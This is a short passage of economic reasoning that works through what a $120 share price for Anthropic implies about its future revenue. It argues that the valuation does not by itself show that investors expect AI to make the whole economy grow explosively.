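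Share prices imply a lot of growth for particular companies. At $120 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $2.2 trillion. For a buyer at that price to earn 10% a year over seven years and then sell at ten times revenue, Anthropic's revenue would have to reach about $424 billion, growing 27% a year from October's run rate. That would still be only about 0.35% of today's world output, so the high share price is no evidence that investors expect AI to make the whole economy grow explosively.
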